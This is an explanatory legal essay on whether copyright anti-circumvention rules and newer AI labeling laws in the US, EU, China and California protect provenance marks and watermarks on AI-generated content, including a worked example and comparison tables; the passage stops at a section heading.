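# Can anti-circumvention law protect provenance marks on AI outputs?

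## Provenance marks and the law against removal tools

A provenance mark is a sign attached to a picture, recording or text that shows where it came from. Companies that run generative AI systems put these marks on their systems' output so that people and software can recognize it as machine-made. A growing number of laws require the marks, and some governments also forbid removing them or supplying tools that do so.

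Copyright law has an older rule of the same type, known as anti-circumvention law. Since the late 1990s, the United States, the European Union and many other jurisdictions have banned breaking digital locks on films, music, books and software, and trading in tools that break them. Bans on removing or disabling AI marks are too new to have much of a track record, so most of what we know about how such bans work in practice comes from copyright.

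### Labels, metadata and watermarks

The simplest mark is a label that people can see or hear, such as a logo in the corner of a video or a spoken notice. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* mentions the visible watermarks in Sora, the company's video generator. Viewers need no equipment to read a visible label, but they can also see where it is, so anyone who wants to remove it can crop the frame or paint over it. Someone who trims a wide video to fit a phone screen may also cut the label off accidentally.

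Provenance metadata is machine-readable data about the content's origin, stored in the same file. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, which calls the records Content Credentials. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), when an AI tool that supports the standard makes an image, it records that the image is new, states that AI generated it, logs the tool and the time, signs the whole record cryptographically and embeds it in the file. The signature lets a program detect any later change to the record or the picture.

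Reading the record requires software. A person can upload the file to a free checking site, or a platform such as LinkedIn or YouTube can read the record and display it. C2PA expects that most people do not know the standard's badge yet.

The signature exposes changes to a record but does not prevent its deletion, much of which is accidental. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or converting a file can also remove the metadata. *Durable Content Credentials*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the C2PA standard, explains that a hosting platform may drop the data merely because its software does not support the standard. A result of "no Content Credentials found" therefore does not show whether a file lost its record or never had one.

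The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* describes an odder case, in which someone photographs an AI-generated picture with a C2PA-enabled camera. The camera signs the new image as its own, with the device, time and place, because it cannot detect that a model made the picture. The new image then carries a valid credential in place of the statement that the picture was AI-generated.

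An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, in the pixels, sound or choice of words. People do not notice it, but a detector program can read it. It can hold only enough data to flag the content or point to a fuller record in an online database, but it can survive handling that would separate a file from its metadata. On a help page about its own marks, OpenAI describes two systems: SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that OpenAI uses for images and audio, and textGrain, for text. Both are meant to withstand common changes such as light edits, copying and pasting, cropping and screenshots, depending on the medium. Heavy cropping, compression, substantial paraphrase or translation can make the watermark undetectable.

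Someone can try to remove an invisible watermark by, for example, running a text through a rewriting model or altering an image slightly all over until the detector fails. How often this works varies a great deal with the watermark and the attacker. C2PA also warns that people can forge watermarks, for example by putting an AI mark on a real photograph. It says that "no single technique is sufficient on its own" and suggests adding fingerprints, which are numbers that a program computes from the content and matches against a database. Fingerprinting doesn't require embedding anything in the file, but a match is only probably correct.

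So a good share of stripping is unintentional. A law against deliberate removal doesn't cover a person who strips a mark just by sharing a screenshot. It also doesn't cover a platform whose old software strips marks, unless the law puts a duty on platforms as well.

### Why a lock needed a law behind it

Digital rights management (DRM) refers to technical locks that limit access to copyrighted works or the copying of them. For example, a publisher may encrypt a film so that only approved players can decrypt it. Provenance marks do not restrict access, and an image looks the same without one. The Content Authenticity Initiative denies that Content Credentials are DRM, since they do not enforce permissions for access. But both DRM and provenance marks last only until somebody works out how to defeat them.

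In *WIPO Copyright Treaties Implementation and On-Line Copyright Infringement Liability Limitation* (1998), the House Judiciary Committee worried that users could now send perfect copies around the world almost instantly. It expected publishers to respond with DRM, encrypting their works and releasing them on payment, and it already expected other people to make a business of decoding them.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, had already told Congress that encryption alone would not protect copyrighted works. Peters (1997) argued in *Statement of Marybeth Peters* that copyright owners had to rely on technology, but that any such device "can in turn be defeated by someone else's ingenuity." Owners therefore needed both copyright and legal protection for the technology guarding their works. Without that legal protection, Peters thought, they would keep their works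 off the internet.

Existing law left a gap. In 1984 the Supreme Court had held, in a case about Sony's video recorders, that the maker of a copying device is not liable for its customers' infringements if the device is merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Peters pointed out that almost any lock-breaking device would pass that test, because somebody could always use it to make fair use of a work (copying that the law permits without the owner's consent) or to open a work whose copyright had expired. And a person who only broke the lock might not infringe copyright at all.

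The international answer came first. On December 20, 1996 a conference in Geneva adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty, named for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for the field. Two articles of the text that WIPO (1996) published matter here:

- Article 11 obliges member countries to give authors adequate protection in law, with remedies that work, when somebody defeats the technical measures guarding their works. This is the rule about locks.
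- Article 12 obliges them to provide remedies against anyone who knowingly removes or alters electronic "rights management information," meaning information that identifies a work, its author or owner, or its terms of use. This is the rule about labels.

The United States implemented both duties in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Section 1201 of the copyright statute covers locks, and section 1202 covers labels, which it calls copyright management information (CMI). The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) did the same in Articles 6 and 7. Its preamble gives the further reason that different national rules could hinder the EU's internal market.

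Of the two rules, the one about labels, section 1202, looks much more like a law protecting AI marks, and the reasons given for it sound like the reasons for marking AI outputs. Peters argued that buyers would not trust an online market if somebody could change the name of a work's owner or pass the work off as free. The House Judiciary Committee wanted to protect consumers from misinformation. The section covers false information as well as missing information, so Congress had something like a forged mark in mind.

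There are two large differences, though. The copyright rule protects whatever information an owner chooses to attach and, as Peters stressed, requires nobody to attach any, whereas the new AI laws require marking. The treaty, the DMCA and the directive also make removal an offense only if the person who removes the information knows, or has reason to know, that the removal will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. A person who strips the AI mark from a fake photograph to fool voters may have no infringement in mind.

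### Banning the act and banning the tool

Anti-circumvention laws contain two kinds of prohibition. An act ban forbids removing or circumventing a protection, while a tool ban forbids making, offering or marketing products or services that other people can use to do so.

The treaty does not mention tools. In 1997 some critics of the American bill therefore urged Congress to punish acts of circumvention and leave products alone. They argued that the treaty required no more and that devices are neutral, since people can use them well or badly. Peters agreed about what the treaty required but still thought the law should cover products. Peters argued that individuals who break locks are hard to discover and hard to get meaningful relief from in court, and that commercial suppliers would "enable and result in large-scale circumvention." Peters also had precedents, since federal law already banned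 the "black boxes" that unscrambled cable and satellite television.

The argument for banning tools depends on the fact that very few people can break a well-made lock, but once one of them has put the method into a program, anyone can use it. A ban on the act of circumvention has to deter every user, most of them at home and out of sight, while a ban on tools has to deter only the suppliers. Suppliers who want customers have to advertise and take payments, which makes it possible to find and sue them.

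The *Copyright Law of the United States* restricts circumvention tools more than the act of circumvention. Where a lock controls access to a work, Congress banned both the act and the tools. Where a lock only prevents copying, Congress banned only the tools, so that someone who had lawfully acquired a work could still get past the lock to make fair use of it. The ban on the act also took effect after a two-year delay, and the Librarian of Congress can lift it for particular classes of works every three years. Neither the delay nor those exemptions apply to the tool bans. The odd result is that a person may be allowed to break a certain lock even though nobody is allowed to sell them the tools to do it. European law is more even, since Article 6 of the directive covers both the act and the tools for both types of lock. Its tool ban also extends to advertising and to possession for commercial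 purposes.

Peters thought everyone agreed that a tool ban should stop people from profiting from products aimed at circumvention, and that it should not block multi-purpose products with substantial lawful uses. Peters saw the difficulty in "the grey area in between." Congress dealt with that area by making the ban depend on a product's design, marketing and other commercial uses, and the House Judiciary Committee gave an assurance that video recorders and personal computers would stay legal. The European Union also wanted to allow devices with another commercially significant purpose, and added that the ban should not hinder research into cryptography.

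Those limits matter a good deal for AI marks. A phone's screenshot function strips metadata from any picture on the screen, but it is a clear example of a dual-use tool (one that can strip marks but has substantial other uses), so no law on the 1990s model would prohibit it. The bottleneck hardly exists for metadata, because anyone with a phone already has the means to remove it. The same is true of a label that a simple crop can remove. A well-made invisible watermark is a better candidate for protection, since defeating it may take skill that most people lack, and they would have to get a tool from someone with that skill.

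The copyright texts ban tools only for breaking locks. Article 12 of the treaty, section 1202 and Article 7 of the directive prohibit removing the information and distributing works without it, but they don't prohibit supplying tools that remove it. A ban on tools for stripping AI marks would therefore serve the purpose of the label rule by the method of the lock rule. Most of the evidence about tool bans concerns locks.

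### What it means to hold removal back

The House Judiciary Committee compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book. We don't judge burglary law by whether it has ended burglary, and it would be odd to judge anti-circumvention law that way. A ban that doesn't stop removal can still reduce it, delay it, make it more expensive, or drive it out of the products that ordinary people use. Delay alone can be valuable. For example, a fake video released just before an election does most of its damage within days, so its mark may only need to last a week.

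The question is how much a ban would prevent people from removing AI marks, compared with having the marks but no ban, and how much harm that would prevent. "Held back" can refer to at least four different quantities.

| Measure | For copyright locks | For AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Availability of tools | Whether people can find or buy a program that breaks the lock | Whether people can find or buy a remover, and whether mainstream apps include one |
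| Ease of use | The skill, time and money that an ordinary user needs to unlock a work | The same, to strip a mark without spoiling the content |
| Amount of circumvention | How many works people unlock, and how often | What share of marked content loses its mark on purpose |
| Harm | Unauthorized copies and lost sales | People deceived, and less trust in marks generally |

How easy a removal tool is to buy, find and use can change separately. A court order may close the company that sells the best-known tool while the same code circulates for free, which makes the tool harder to buy but not much harder to find. The free code may still be useless to someone who cannot install it.

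The link between amount and harm also differs between the two fields. With a film, one skilled person can break the lock once and share the open copy with everybody, so a tiny amount of circumvention can do nearly all the harm. With AI marks, each new fake needs its own removal, which gives a tool ban more occasions to get in the way. (Once somebody has stripped a fake, of course, it can spread as freely as the film.)

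The amount of removal is the hardest of the four to observe. A successful removal leaves a file that looks like one that never carried a mark, so nobody can count removals by inspecting what circulates online. Availability is far easier to check because a researcher can search for the tools, but a tool that is easy to find may have few users.

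## Whether copyright law already protects AI marks

Copyright law mostly does not protect AI marks. Section 1201 protects technology that controls access to a work or prevents copying, and an AI mark does neither. Section 1202 comes closer because it protects information attached to a work, but it applies only where removing that information would help somebody infringe a copyright. A picture made entirely by a machine has no copyright in the United States, so there is usually nothing to infringe. Some marked pictures do fall under section 1202, but identifying them requires checking the elements of both sections.

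### A mark is not a lock

Under the current text in PolicyRisk's *§1201 Circumvention of copyright protection systems*, a measure "effectively controls access to a work" if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can gain access to the work. Even a weak password can qualify, because "effectively" has little to do with strength here. The measure must make the viewer need something, such as a key or an approved player, to see the work. Anyone can view a watermarked picture without such a key or player. A file with Content Credentials also opens in any image viewer, because the standard signs the picture but does not encrypt it.

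Two federal appeals court decisions show how judges treat a protection measure that leaves another way in. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2004), Lexmark had put chips in its toner cartridges that the printer checked electronically. Static Control sold chips that imitated Lexmark's so that other companies' cartridges would work. Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the program that ran the printer. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who had bought the printer could read the program straight from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

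In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the measure controlled access to some parts of a work but not others. Blizzard ran the online game World of Warcraft and used a program called Warden to detect bots. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the game automatically. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden did not control access to the game's code or its individual pictures and sounds, because these sat on each player's hard drive and the player could open them without going through Warden. But the live game world existed only while a player was connected to Blizzard's servers. Warden controlled access to that world because it could cut the connection, so Glider fell under the tool ban.

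An AI mark doesn't block access to the work that carries it. The nearest thing to Warden would be a platform that scans uploads for a watermark and rejects marked pictures. That check limits where people can post a picture, but anyone who has the file can still see it. Someone could also build a viewer that refuses to open files without a mark, but then removing the mark would prevent access to the picture rather than allow it.

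The other half of section 1201 covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, which include copying, distribution and public display. A measure qualifies if it "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits the exercise of" such a right. Blizzard lost its claim under this half because Warden did not stop players from copying the game. An owner might argue that a traceable watermark "otherwise limits" copying by deterring it. That argument seems weak, since an ordinary copyright notice also deters copying, and Congress dealt with notices separately in section 1202.

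A signal hidden in content can form part of a technical lock if devices are built to respond to it. Section 1201 required analog video recorders to respond to certain copy-control signals, either by not copying a protected tape or by producing a badly distorted picture. It does not require makers of other consumer electronics, computers or telecommunications products to design them to respond to any particular measure, so a phone that does not respond to AI watermarks is lawful under the section.

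This also disposes of the tool ban. A product or service falls under that ban if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
- The supplier, or somebody acting with the supplier, markets it knowing that it is for use in circumvention.

A website that only removes AI watermarks clearly seems to meet all of these tests. An ordinary photo editor meets none, but if its maker advertised it as a way to remove the Sora logo, it would meet the marketing test, which is enough on its own. However, each test covers only tools for circumventing a measure that controls access or protects a copyright owner's right. If an AI mark does neither, section 1201 does not prohibit the website, however it is advertised. Legislators who want to ban tools for removing AI marks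 would then have to write a new definition of the measures that tools may not circumvent.

### When a mark counts as copyright information

Section 1202 can protect things that only inform. Its definition of CMI in the *Copyright Law of the United States* lists a work's title and other information identifying it, the names of its author and owner, certain performers' and writers' names, the terms of use, and numbers, symbols or links that refer to any of this. The list does not include how an author made the work.

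Whether an AI mark qualifies as copyright management information (CMI) therefore depends on what it contains. A Content Credentials record that names a photographer and a license contains CMI, even if the accompanying statement about AI use does not qualify. A bare "AI-generated" label could arguably count as "other information identifying the work," but that phrase more naturally means information about which work it is. A generator's logo names the tool, whose maker is usually neither the work's author nor its owner. A watermark that holds only a serial number would qualify if the number led to a record containing an author's name.

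The definition of CMI ends with "such other information as the Register of Copyrights may prescribe by regulation," so the Register could perhaps add AI provenance without a new statute. The mark would then count as CMI, but the section's other requirements would still apply.

An invisible mark may also not qualify as CMI because CMI has to be "conveyed" with the work. The Fifth Circuit considered that word in August 2026, when a Mississippi newspaper publisher sued the NewsBreak app. The publisher said its web addresses were CMI and the app had removed them by showing full articles under its own addresses. In *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*, Judge Higginson (2026) wrote that conveying is "external-facing by nature," so a court has to consider how a recipient would understand the information. Web addresses mainly tell a computer where to look. The court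 set a high bar for treating a web address as CMI but did not rule it out, and it left open whether removing one would break the law.

The same opinion gives watermarked Getty images as a classic example of CMI. Those watermarks are visible and name a company that licenses pictures, whereas a signal that only a detector can read is harder to classify. Machine-readable data is not excluded, since the statute covers information "in digital form" and the Fifth Circuit had earlier accepted that a PDF's file name can be CMI. But a viewer without a detector receives no notice from such a signal. Higginson also read "links" to mean reasonably stable links to a page that displays copyright information. A watermark that points to an online record would probably have to meet that test too, and would be unlikely to meet it if the company running the database closed it.

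### What the remover has to know

The person must remove or alter the CMI intentionally, without the authority of the copyright owner or the law, and knowing that the removal will help or hide an infringement. Having reason to know about the infringement is enough in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Someone who passes on a work after another person has removed its CMI must also know about the removal.

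The intent requirement excludes most accidental removal of marks, and the infringement requirement also excludes much deliberate removal. Judge Chhabria (2025) applied the infringement requirement in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit in which authors accused Meta of removing copyright information from books it used to train AI. He had found the training to be fair use on the evidence in that case. Under his reasoning, a remover does not intend to assist an infringement if the use they mean to assist is fair use and they believe it is. A satirist who strips the mark from someone's AI picture to make a parody might have the same defense.

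Forged marks get similar treatment. Section 1202 prohibits supplying false CMI, but only when someone does so knowingly and with the intent to assist or hide an infringement. Suppose a politician's aide puts an AI mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. The aide wants people to disbelieve the picture and may have no interest in infringing its copyright. (The mark might not be CMI in the first place.)

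Section 1202 does not ban tools, so a company that supplies a mark remover does not violate it unless the company itself removes marks or distributes altered material. An online service that strips marks from its customers' uploads faces more legal risk than a company selling a program, because the service arguably removes the marks itself, but a violation would still have to meet the section's other requirements.

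### What the lawsuits against AI companies have settled

In most recent disputes over section 1202, authors, programmers and publishers accuse AI companies of removing their names and license terms. The courts' rulings still matter for the reverse case, where someone removes an AI mark, because they define what counts as removal.

The most important case is Doe v. GitHub. Programmers published code on GitHub under licenses that required anyone copying it to keep the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, coding tools trained on that code, sometimes produced what the complaint called "essentially verbatim" copies without the notices. The trial judge dismissed the claims, holding that section 1202 applies only to identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI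 in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024).

Courts disagreed about this "identicality" rule. The law firm Venable (2024) noted that federal trial courts in Nevada and southern Texas had not required identical copies. In a student note for the *Stanford Law Review*, Bersh (2026) argued for applying the rule to language models because exact matches with training data are the cases where removal is both clear and technically avoidable. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, urged the appeals court to reject the rule. The group feared that a company could otherwise strip notices on a huge scale and escape liability because its copies differed slightly from the originals.

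On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal for a more basic reason. Judge Miller (2026) wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that the tools do not remove information from an existing copy but "create new works that never contained that information." The programmers had standing to sue because they plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but they had no claim under section 1202. They also argued that the companies removed the notices while preparing the training data, but the court refused to consider that theory because they had forfeited it.

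So resemblance alone isn't enough, and a plaintiff needs facts showing that somebody removed or altered the information on a copy. *Doe v. Github* (CCIA, 2026), an article by a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting GitHub, adds that similarity can still serve as circumstantial evidence of removal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also supported GitHub's side. Its article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomed the ruling as the defeat of an attempt to stretch a narrow provision. Trial courts in Nevada must follow the decision because they belong to the Ninth Circuit, but those in Texas need not.

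The theory about training data is still viable elsewhere. *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (McDermott, 2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit revived a suit by two publishers that a trial court had dismissed for lack of standing. One of the publishers, Raw Story, accuses OpenAI of removing titles and authors' names while extracting the text of articles for training (Raw Story, 2026). The appeals court found it plausible that this process involved unauthorized copying, a traditional kind of copyright injury, and told the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint. It did not decide whether OpenAI had violated section 1202. The Second and Ninth Circuits do not yet conflict, because the Ninth rejected a claim about outputs while the Second let a claim about inputs proceed. A California judge dismissed a 3D artist's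 suit over training data but gave the artist permission to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could weaken protection for AI marks. Someone can defeat an invisible watermark by having a second model redraw the picture or reword the text, and could then argue that the second model created a new work that never carried the mark. A court might well answer that the person put in a marked copy and got out the same picture without the mark, which looks a lot like removal. Doe does not settle the point, because the programmers complained about a model trained on billions of lines of code, and nobody had given it a single marked file to remove the mark.

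### The authorship gap

Both sections depend on copyright. Section 1201 covers measures that guard "a work protected under this title," and section 1202 requires knowledge of an infringement of a right under the same title. One of the programs in Lexmark, a tiny one on the toner cartridge, may have been too slight for copyright. The court observed that if it was not copyrightable, section 1201 could not protect it.

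In the United States, purely machine-made output has no copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named an AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

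Thaler v. Perlmutter left open how much a person has to contribute. A January 2025 Copyright Office report concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give a person enough control over the result. Copyright can cover what a person adds, such as their own drawing that remains visible in the output, creative changes made afterwards, or the arrangement of several pictures. In 2023 the Office had applied this approach to a comic book with pictures generated by Midjourney. It accepted copyright in the author's text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not in the individual pictures. Copying a single picture from that book would not infringe the author's copyright, so removing a mark from the picture would not conceal an infringement of that copyright.

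Copyright law is less likely to protect an AI mark when a machine made more of the picture, which is also when it is more useful to tell viewers that a machine was involved.

There is an exception when an AI-generated picture infringes someone else's copyright, for example by reproducing a real photograph or a film character. A person who strips the picture's mark to hide the copying may have the required knowledge of an infringement, even though the picture has no copyright of its own. The mark must still be CMI, and a note saying only that a generator was used probably doesn't qualify. A Content Credentials record that lists the original photograph and its author would be a much better basis for a claim.

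### The European version

The EU's 2001 copyright directive differs somewhat in wording from American law but gives much the same result, and its tests for banned tools are close to the American ones. Article 6 protects technology "designed to prevent or restrict acts" that the rights holder has not authorized. Its examples of effective protection include encryption, scrambling and copy-control mechanisms. An AI mark that only informs does not restrict anything, so neither the directive's ban on circumvention nor its ban on circumvention tools applies.

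Article 7, the counterpart of section 1202, protects only information "provided by rightholders." This fits AI marks poorly, because a generator's operator usually inserts them automatically and may have no rights in the picture. Article 7 also lacks an equivalent of the American ban on supplying false information, so it is even less useful against forged marks.

The authorship gap may be somewhat narrower in Europe. EU copyright requires the author's own intellectual creation, which generally means free and creative choices by a person. But Articles 6 and 7 also protect related rights, including those of record and film producers, which do not require originality. A company that releases an AI-generated song might hold a producer's right in the recording even if nobody holds copyright in the music. It is disputed whether this right covers a recording that a machine made without any performance.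 The right would not protect a still picture.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Where sections 1201 and 1202 apply, the penalties are substantial. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can order the violator to stop, impound devices and have them destroyed, and award either the injured person's actual losses and the violator's profits or statutory damages within a set range.

| | Section 1201 (locks) | Section 1202 (copyright information) |
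|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | $200 to $2,500 per act, device or service | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
| Repeat violation within three years of a judgment | Up to triple | Up to triple |
| Violator who had no reason to know | Court may reduce or cancel damages | Court may reduce or cancel damages |
| Criminal penalty, first offense | Up to $500,000 and five years in prison | Up to $500,000 and five years in prison |

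A repeat criminal offense can bring a fine of $1 million and ten years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the person acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. That requirement would cover a business selling circumvention devices but not a political activist who strips marks for free.

Private parties can sue only if they have suffered an injury. In the Raw Story case, the appeals court found the alleged injury sufficient because it resembled ordinary copyright infringement. People deceived by a fake picture have suffered a different kind of harm, and even if a court recognized it, they would still have to prove every element of section 1202.

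### One picture, element by element

Suppose Ana types a single sentence into an image generator and gets a realistic picture of a burning oil refinery. The picture has a visible logo, a Content Credentials record stating that AI made it, and an invisible watermark. Ben finds it online, crops out the logo, and takes a screenshot to remove the record. He runs the screenshot through a remover until the detector no longer finds the watermark, then posts it as a news photograph.

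In a second version, Ana paints the refinery and the crowd in front of it herself and uses AI only for the smoke. The parts she painted have enough human authorship for copyright, and the Content Credentials record also names her as the author. Ben does the same as before, without her permission.

| Element | Entirely AI-generated | Ana's own painting with AI smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a copyrighted work? | No | Yes, in Ana's contribution |
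| Does the mark control access or restrict copying? | No | No |
| Is the mark CMI? | Probably not | Ana's name is; the statement about AI probably isn't |
| Did Ben remove it intentionally and without authority? | Intentionally, but there is no copyright owner to ask | Yes |
| Did he know, or have reason to know, that this would aid or hide an infringement? | No, unless the picture copies someone else's work | Probably, unless his use is fair |
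| Is the remover's seller liable under the tool ban? | No | No |
| Result | No violation | Ana has a plausible claim under section 1202 |

Ben's false caption does not change the first result. Calling the picture a news photograph is a lie about how it was made, but section 1202 covers only lies about copyright information that are meant to aid or conceal infringement. In the second version, if Ben credits the picture to himself to hide that he copied it from Ana, she may also have a claim for false CMI.

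Even in the second version, the law protects Ana's credit better than it protects the public's knowledge that AI was involved. If Ben kept her name on the picture and deleted only the statement about AI, her claim against him for removing it would be much weaker.

If Ana strips the mark herself, she isn't liable under either section. If she owns the copyright, she can authorize the removal, and if nobody owns one, her picture can't be infringed, so the removal conceals no infringement of it. This is probably the most common situation in which a mark on a fake matters, since a person who generates a picture to deceive people has a strong reason to remove the mark before anyone else sees it.

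## Laws and bills written to protect AI marks

Copyright law leaves most AI marks unprotected, so legislators who want to protect them have had to write new rules. China has gone furthest, banning both the malicious removal of AI labels and the supply of tools for it since September 2025. Of two bills in the US Senate, one mainly targets removal tools and the other mainly targets the act of removal. California and the European Union mostly regulate the companies that generate or distribute AI content, and neither bans the general public from removing marks or selling removal tools.

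### Where the texts stand

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, released its rules for labeling AI-generated content and a mandatory technical standard on March 14, 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2025). AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, provides an unofficial English translation of the rules. They took effect on September 1, 2025.

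The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Brian Schatz, would require AI companies to mark realistic pictures, video and audio, and its section 3 would protect the marks. An older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), or COPIED Act, would only require companies to offer marks to users who want them. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced it on April 9, 2025, and BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, lists its referral to committee that day as the last action. It repeats unchanged the provisions on removal and enforcement from a July 2024 version, preserved in AGORA's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2024), which lapsed with the previous Congress. Both current bills will lapse unless Congress passes them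 by early January 2027.

The California Legislature passed the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) as SB 942. In 2025, AB 853 extended the act to online platforms, sites that host AI models, and camera makers. The act took effect on August 2, 2026, but SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) rewrote much of it on September 30, effective immediately. A companion law of the same day, *AB 2713* (GovBuddy, 2026), revised the platform rules before their start date of January 1, 2027.

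In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark the output in a machine-readable way. It also requires deployers, the organizations that use such systems, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text. The duties began on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, generators already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the marking duty, which now covers both old and new systems.

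Two further documents explain how to comply. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed commitments that companies may adopt. The European Commission (2026) has judged the code adequate, and by November 18 its section for providers had 103 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, interpret Article 50 but are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on the act, as the law firm William Fry notes in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

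| | China: Labeling Measures | US: AI Labeling Act | US: COPIED Act | California: AI Transparency Act | EU: Article 50 and the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Everyone, with extra duties for AI services and platforms | Everyone, with extra duties for AI companies and large platforms | Everyone, with extra duties for toolmakers and large platforms | AI companies, their licensees, model-hosting sites, large platforms, camera makers | Providers and deployers |
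| Act ban | Yes | For platforms; for others, only some related conduct | Yes | For platforms only | No, but the code has providers forbid removal in their terms |
| Tool ban | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Required intent | Malice | Varies: deception, financial benefit or promotion; none for platforms | Knowing removal that furthers a deceptive or unfair practice; none for platforms | Platforms must act knowingly | None |
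| Forged marks | Banned if malicious | Banned in several forms | Covers only changes to existing marks | No general ban | No general ban |
| Research exemption | None | Good-faith testing of marks and detectors | Platforms' research into their own security | None | None |
| Penalty | Depends on other laws | Section 3: up to $2,500 per act or product, or $25,000 per violation | Federal Trade Commission penalties, and damages | Usually $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
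| Status, December 2026 | In force | Bill | Bill | In force; platform rules start January 1, 2027 | In force |

Other Asian governments have addressed the removal of AI marks. India's amended internet rules, in force since February 2026, require services that generate synthetic content to label it and embed lasting metadata, and forbid them to enable the removal of the label or metadata. South Korea's government announced in December 2025 that it would seek a ban on removing or altering AI labels.

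### Removing a mark yourself

Article 10 of the Chinese rules bars "any organization or individual" from maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing a label that the rules provide for. The text does not define malice. The ban presumably does not cover a person who crops a video to fit a phone screen, but it is less clear whether it covers someone who paints over a logo for aesthetic reasons.

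Article 9 gives that person a lawful alternative by letting users ask a generator's operator for a version without the visible label. The operator must first explain the user's own labeling duties in the service agreement and then keep logs for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata should remain. Anyone who publishes the content on a platform must also declare that AI made it.

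The COPIED Act would make it unlawful to knowingly remove, alter or disable provenance information, but only if doing so furthers an "unfair or deceptive act or practice" in or affecting commerce. The quoted phrase comes from consumer protection law. It clearly covers a shop that strips the AI mark from a fake photograph of its product, but probably not an activist who strips one from a fake photograph of a politician. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* leaves out this condition and describes a ban on interference by anyone. The bill also protects only machine-readable information, so cropping out a visible logo would not violate it.

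The AI Labeling Act has no plain act ban for individuals at all, which is surprising given that its section 3 is titled "Protection of Disclosures." The section contains three prohibitions:

- Nobody may add provenance information they know to be false in order to enable, facilitate or conceal the circumvention or falsification of a mark. The person must act knowingly, and must intend to deceive somebody or be substantially likely to.
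- Nobody may, knowingly and for financial benefit, help or hide circumvention or falsification by distributing AI content without its required mark, or other content with an AI mark.
- Nobody may deliberately make, import or offer to the public certain tools for removing or forging marks.

A person who strips a mark, adds nothing false and earns nothing from it breaks none of these rules. Ben stripped the marks from Ana's AI-generated picture of a burning refinery and posted it as a news photograph. Removing the marks would still be lawful, but his caption probably wouldn't be, because it gives false information about the picture's origin and hides what he did. Without a caption, he would be liable only if he posted the picture for money. None of this depends on who owns the picture or whether anyone does, so the bill would treat Ana the same way if she stripped the marks from her own picture.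 The bill therefore avoids the authorship gap that makes copyright law of so little use here.

Europe deals with the removal of marks mostly through contracts. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the code requires providers to forbid removal and tampering in their acceptable use policies, without making them responsible for whether users obey. Another firm, PLMJ, lists the same clause as a recommendation. The code's table of contents somewhat supports Slaughter and May's reading, since it labels several measures "optional" but not "Non-removal of markings".

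Whichever reading is right, terms of use bind only people who have accepted them. Ana accepted them when she used the generator, so the provider could close her account for stripping the mark from her own picture. Ben found the picture online and may never have agreed to any terms. Copyright law may help against Ben, but never against Ana.

Article 50 can still apply to some people who strip marks, because its disclosure duty holds whether or not the mark is intact. A company that publishes an AI deepfake in an advertising campaign breaks that duty if it deletes the mark and doesn't disclose that the deepfake is artificial. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity have no such duty, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes them.

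### Supplying the means

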